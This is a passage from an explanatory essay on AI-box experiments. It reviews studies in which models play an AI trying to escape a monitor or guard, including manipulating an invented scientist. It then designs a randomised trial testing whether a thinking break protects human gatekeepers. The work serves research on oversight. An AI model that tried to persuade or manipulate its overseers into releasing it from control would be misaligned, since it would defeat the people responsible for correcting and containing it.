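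### Games between models

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have put a language model in the box against human gatekeepers who were trying to refuse. The closest experiments use models as both the boxed AI and the gatekeeper.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ran a game called Wargames in which one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays its monitor. In each of five rounds, both submit a list of actions. A third model, the narrator, decides what happens in each round and, at the end, whether the AI escaped. The researchers ran 50 games for each pairing. More capable models were better monitors but hardly any better at escaping.

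The AI can win this game without persuading its monitor, because it wins if the narrator says it got out. In 12% of the games, the narrator, which is also a model, invented a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma for the AI to manipulate. The win rates are also quite uncertain because each pairing played only 50 games. If a pairing splits its games evenly, the 95% interval for the win rate is about 14 percentage points either way.

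*I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024) came closer to an AI-box conversation. The same model played both a guard and a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or help to escape. Human readers judged whether the guard had agreed. Depending on the model, the guard granted the extra hour in 23% to 65% of conversations but allowed an escape in only about 3% to 6.5%.

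The low escape rates are weak evidence that the guards were firm, because the prisoner often did not ask to escape. The table's last column is an estimate that assumes no prisoner escaped without trying.

| Model in both roles | Prisoner escaped | Prisoner never tried to persuade the guard | Success when the prisoner tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3.4% | 90.9% | about 37% |
| Command R | 5.0% | 68.1% | about 16% |
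| Orca 2 | 6.5% | 47.9% | about 12% |

Llama 3's guard looks the strictest in the first column and the most lenient in the last. AI-box games have the same problem on a smaller scale, since MileyCyrus wasn't trying to win against Dorikka. A report should therefore record whether the AI player seriously tried to win.

These games can't measure human resistance, because a model playing a guard has no money to lose and doesn't get tired after four hours. It may also respond to arguments in ways people don't. Moore and colleagues had a language model rate how human each participant's reactions seemed, from 0 to 100. Real people averaged 80, while a model told only to act as a participant averaged about 65. A more elaborate simulation, which tracked a set of connected beliefs, scored 81. Using one model to judge another is a weak test of humanness, but simple role-playing did badly even on this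 test. Organisers could still use such games to find loopholes in a new ruleset before asking people to spend two hours on it.

### An opponent that changes during the study

A trial with real gatekeepers and a language model would face problems that researchers already know from other work. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had studied whether access to AI helps people perform tasks, mostly through randomised trials. They identified nine kinds of methodological problem and rated how specific each was to language models. Only the problem of making sure that participants get the planned treatment received the highest rating. A company may update its model or adjust its safety filters partway through a study, so later participants face a different system under the same name.

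People who play the AI change too. Tuxedage learned from every game, so his last gatekeeper faced a more experienced opponent than his first. Researchers can't prevent a person from learning, but they can keep using one version of a model, which is one of the solutions Paskov and colleagues list. An openly available model is safest because the organisers can run it on their own computers, where nobody else can alter it.

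Another problem is interference, which occurs when people in one group affect those in another. For example, the anonymous gatekeeper read Tuxedage's reports before playing him. People's familiarity with AI also changes over time. Almost nobody in 2002 had held a long conversation with a capable machine, but hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week. A release rate measured in one year may therefore be wrong a few years later, even if the model and rules stay the same.

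AI-box experiments would raise some new problems. The experts' studies dealt with AI that helps its users, but a boxed AI works against the gatekeeper, and a model may refuse that role. Engels and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Haiku out of Wargames because it wouldn't play.

### A trial of two rules

Suppose organisers want to know whether time to think protects a gatekeeper. Version A follows the 2002 protocol, so if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, that week can pass in one line of text. After the first hour, Version B adds a real half-hour break, which the gatekeeper spends alone with the log. Both versions include two hours of conversation.

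The number of gatekeepers depends on how large a difference the organisers want to be able to detect. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the release rates under the two versions and *p̄* their average. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each version needs

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

gatekeepers. If the break cuts the release rate from 30% to 10%, this gives (1.109 + 0.461)² / 0.04, or about 62. The trial therefore needs 124 two-hour sessions. Fisher's exact test is more cautious and would raise the number to about 72 per version.

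| Release rates to tell apart | Gatekeepers per version | Hours of conversation in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | 32 | 128 |
| 10% and 30% | 62 | 248 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 | 796 |

A trial of 124 people is quite feasible. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

Organisers would admit only people who state in writing that no AI could talk them into releasing it, explain why, and put their chance of giving in below 5%. They would turn away anyone who had read logs of earlier games or knew another participant. A computer would assign each participant a version of the experiment only after they had joined, so that a dislike of one version couldn't affect who took part in it.

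**The AI.** One stored model would play every game with the same instructions, replying at human speed and in messages of human length. About ten pilot games would show whether it tries to get out and whether it ever succeeds. If gatekeepers never release it, the trial can't show that one version is safer. Humans could play the AI instead if 31 of them played four games each, two under each version, so that differences in skill would largely cancel out.

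A control group of another 62 gatekeepers would play under Version A with the same stakes, but their AI would answer questions for two hours without arguing for its release. This brings the total to 186 sessions. If nobody in this group releases the AI, the rate of release without persuasion is probably below 5%. If several do, some of the releases in the main groups have causes other than persuasion.

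Every gatekeeper would receive $40 for taking part, plus a bonus for keeping the AI in. The bonus would build up evenly to $100 over the two hours of conversation, and a gatekeeper who released the AI would lose all of it. Someone who withdrew after an hour would keep $50 of the bonus. Withdrawing would always pay more than releasing the AI, and staying to the end without releasing it would pay the most. The organisers would owe at most $26,040.

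The organisers would publish the number of sessions in advance, run all of them and analyse the results once. If they checked the results five times during the trial and stopped as soon as a difference seemed significant, the risk of a false alarm would rise from 5% to about 14%. They could end the trial early if it was harming people, but not because of the results. Each session would also end after two hours of conversation, with no extensions.

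Participants who withdrew would stay in the group the computer assigned them to and count as non-releases in the main analysis. This matters because people may leave one group more often than another, as happened in two of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The organisers would then repeat the analysis on the least favourable assumption, that everyone who left Version B would have released the AI and nobody who left Version A would have. If a difference remained, withdrawals would be unlikely to explain it.

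Two readers, one of them a sceptic nominated by doubters, would judge the log of each session without knowing its version. An assistant would first remove the ending, the times and any mention of the break. The readers would then decide whether the gatekeeper had tried to refuse, whether the AI had made a serious attempt and whether either had broken a rule. After that, they would see the ending and decide whether it was a knowing and voluntary release. If they read the ending first, they might be tempted to conclude that every gatekeeper who gave in hadn't really tried to refuse.

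Gatekeepers could also privately rate every 15 minutes how likely they were to release the AI, much as Moore and colleagues' participants reported their opinions. The ratings would help distinguish gatekeepers who never wavered from those who, like Alexei, came close to releasing the AI but refused. The question might remind gatekeepers of their resolution, but it would do so equally under both versions.

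If 19 of the 62 gatekeepers released the AI under Version A and 6 of 62 under Version B, the difference would be 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 35. The organisers could conclude that the break had helped these gatekeepers against this model, but they could not tell whether the effect was small or large.
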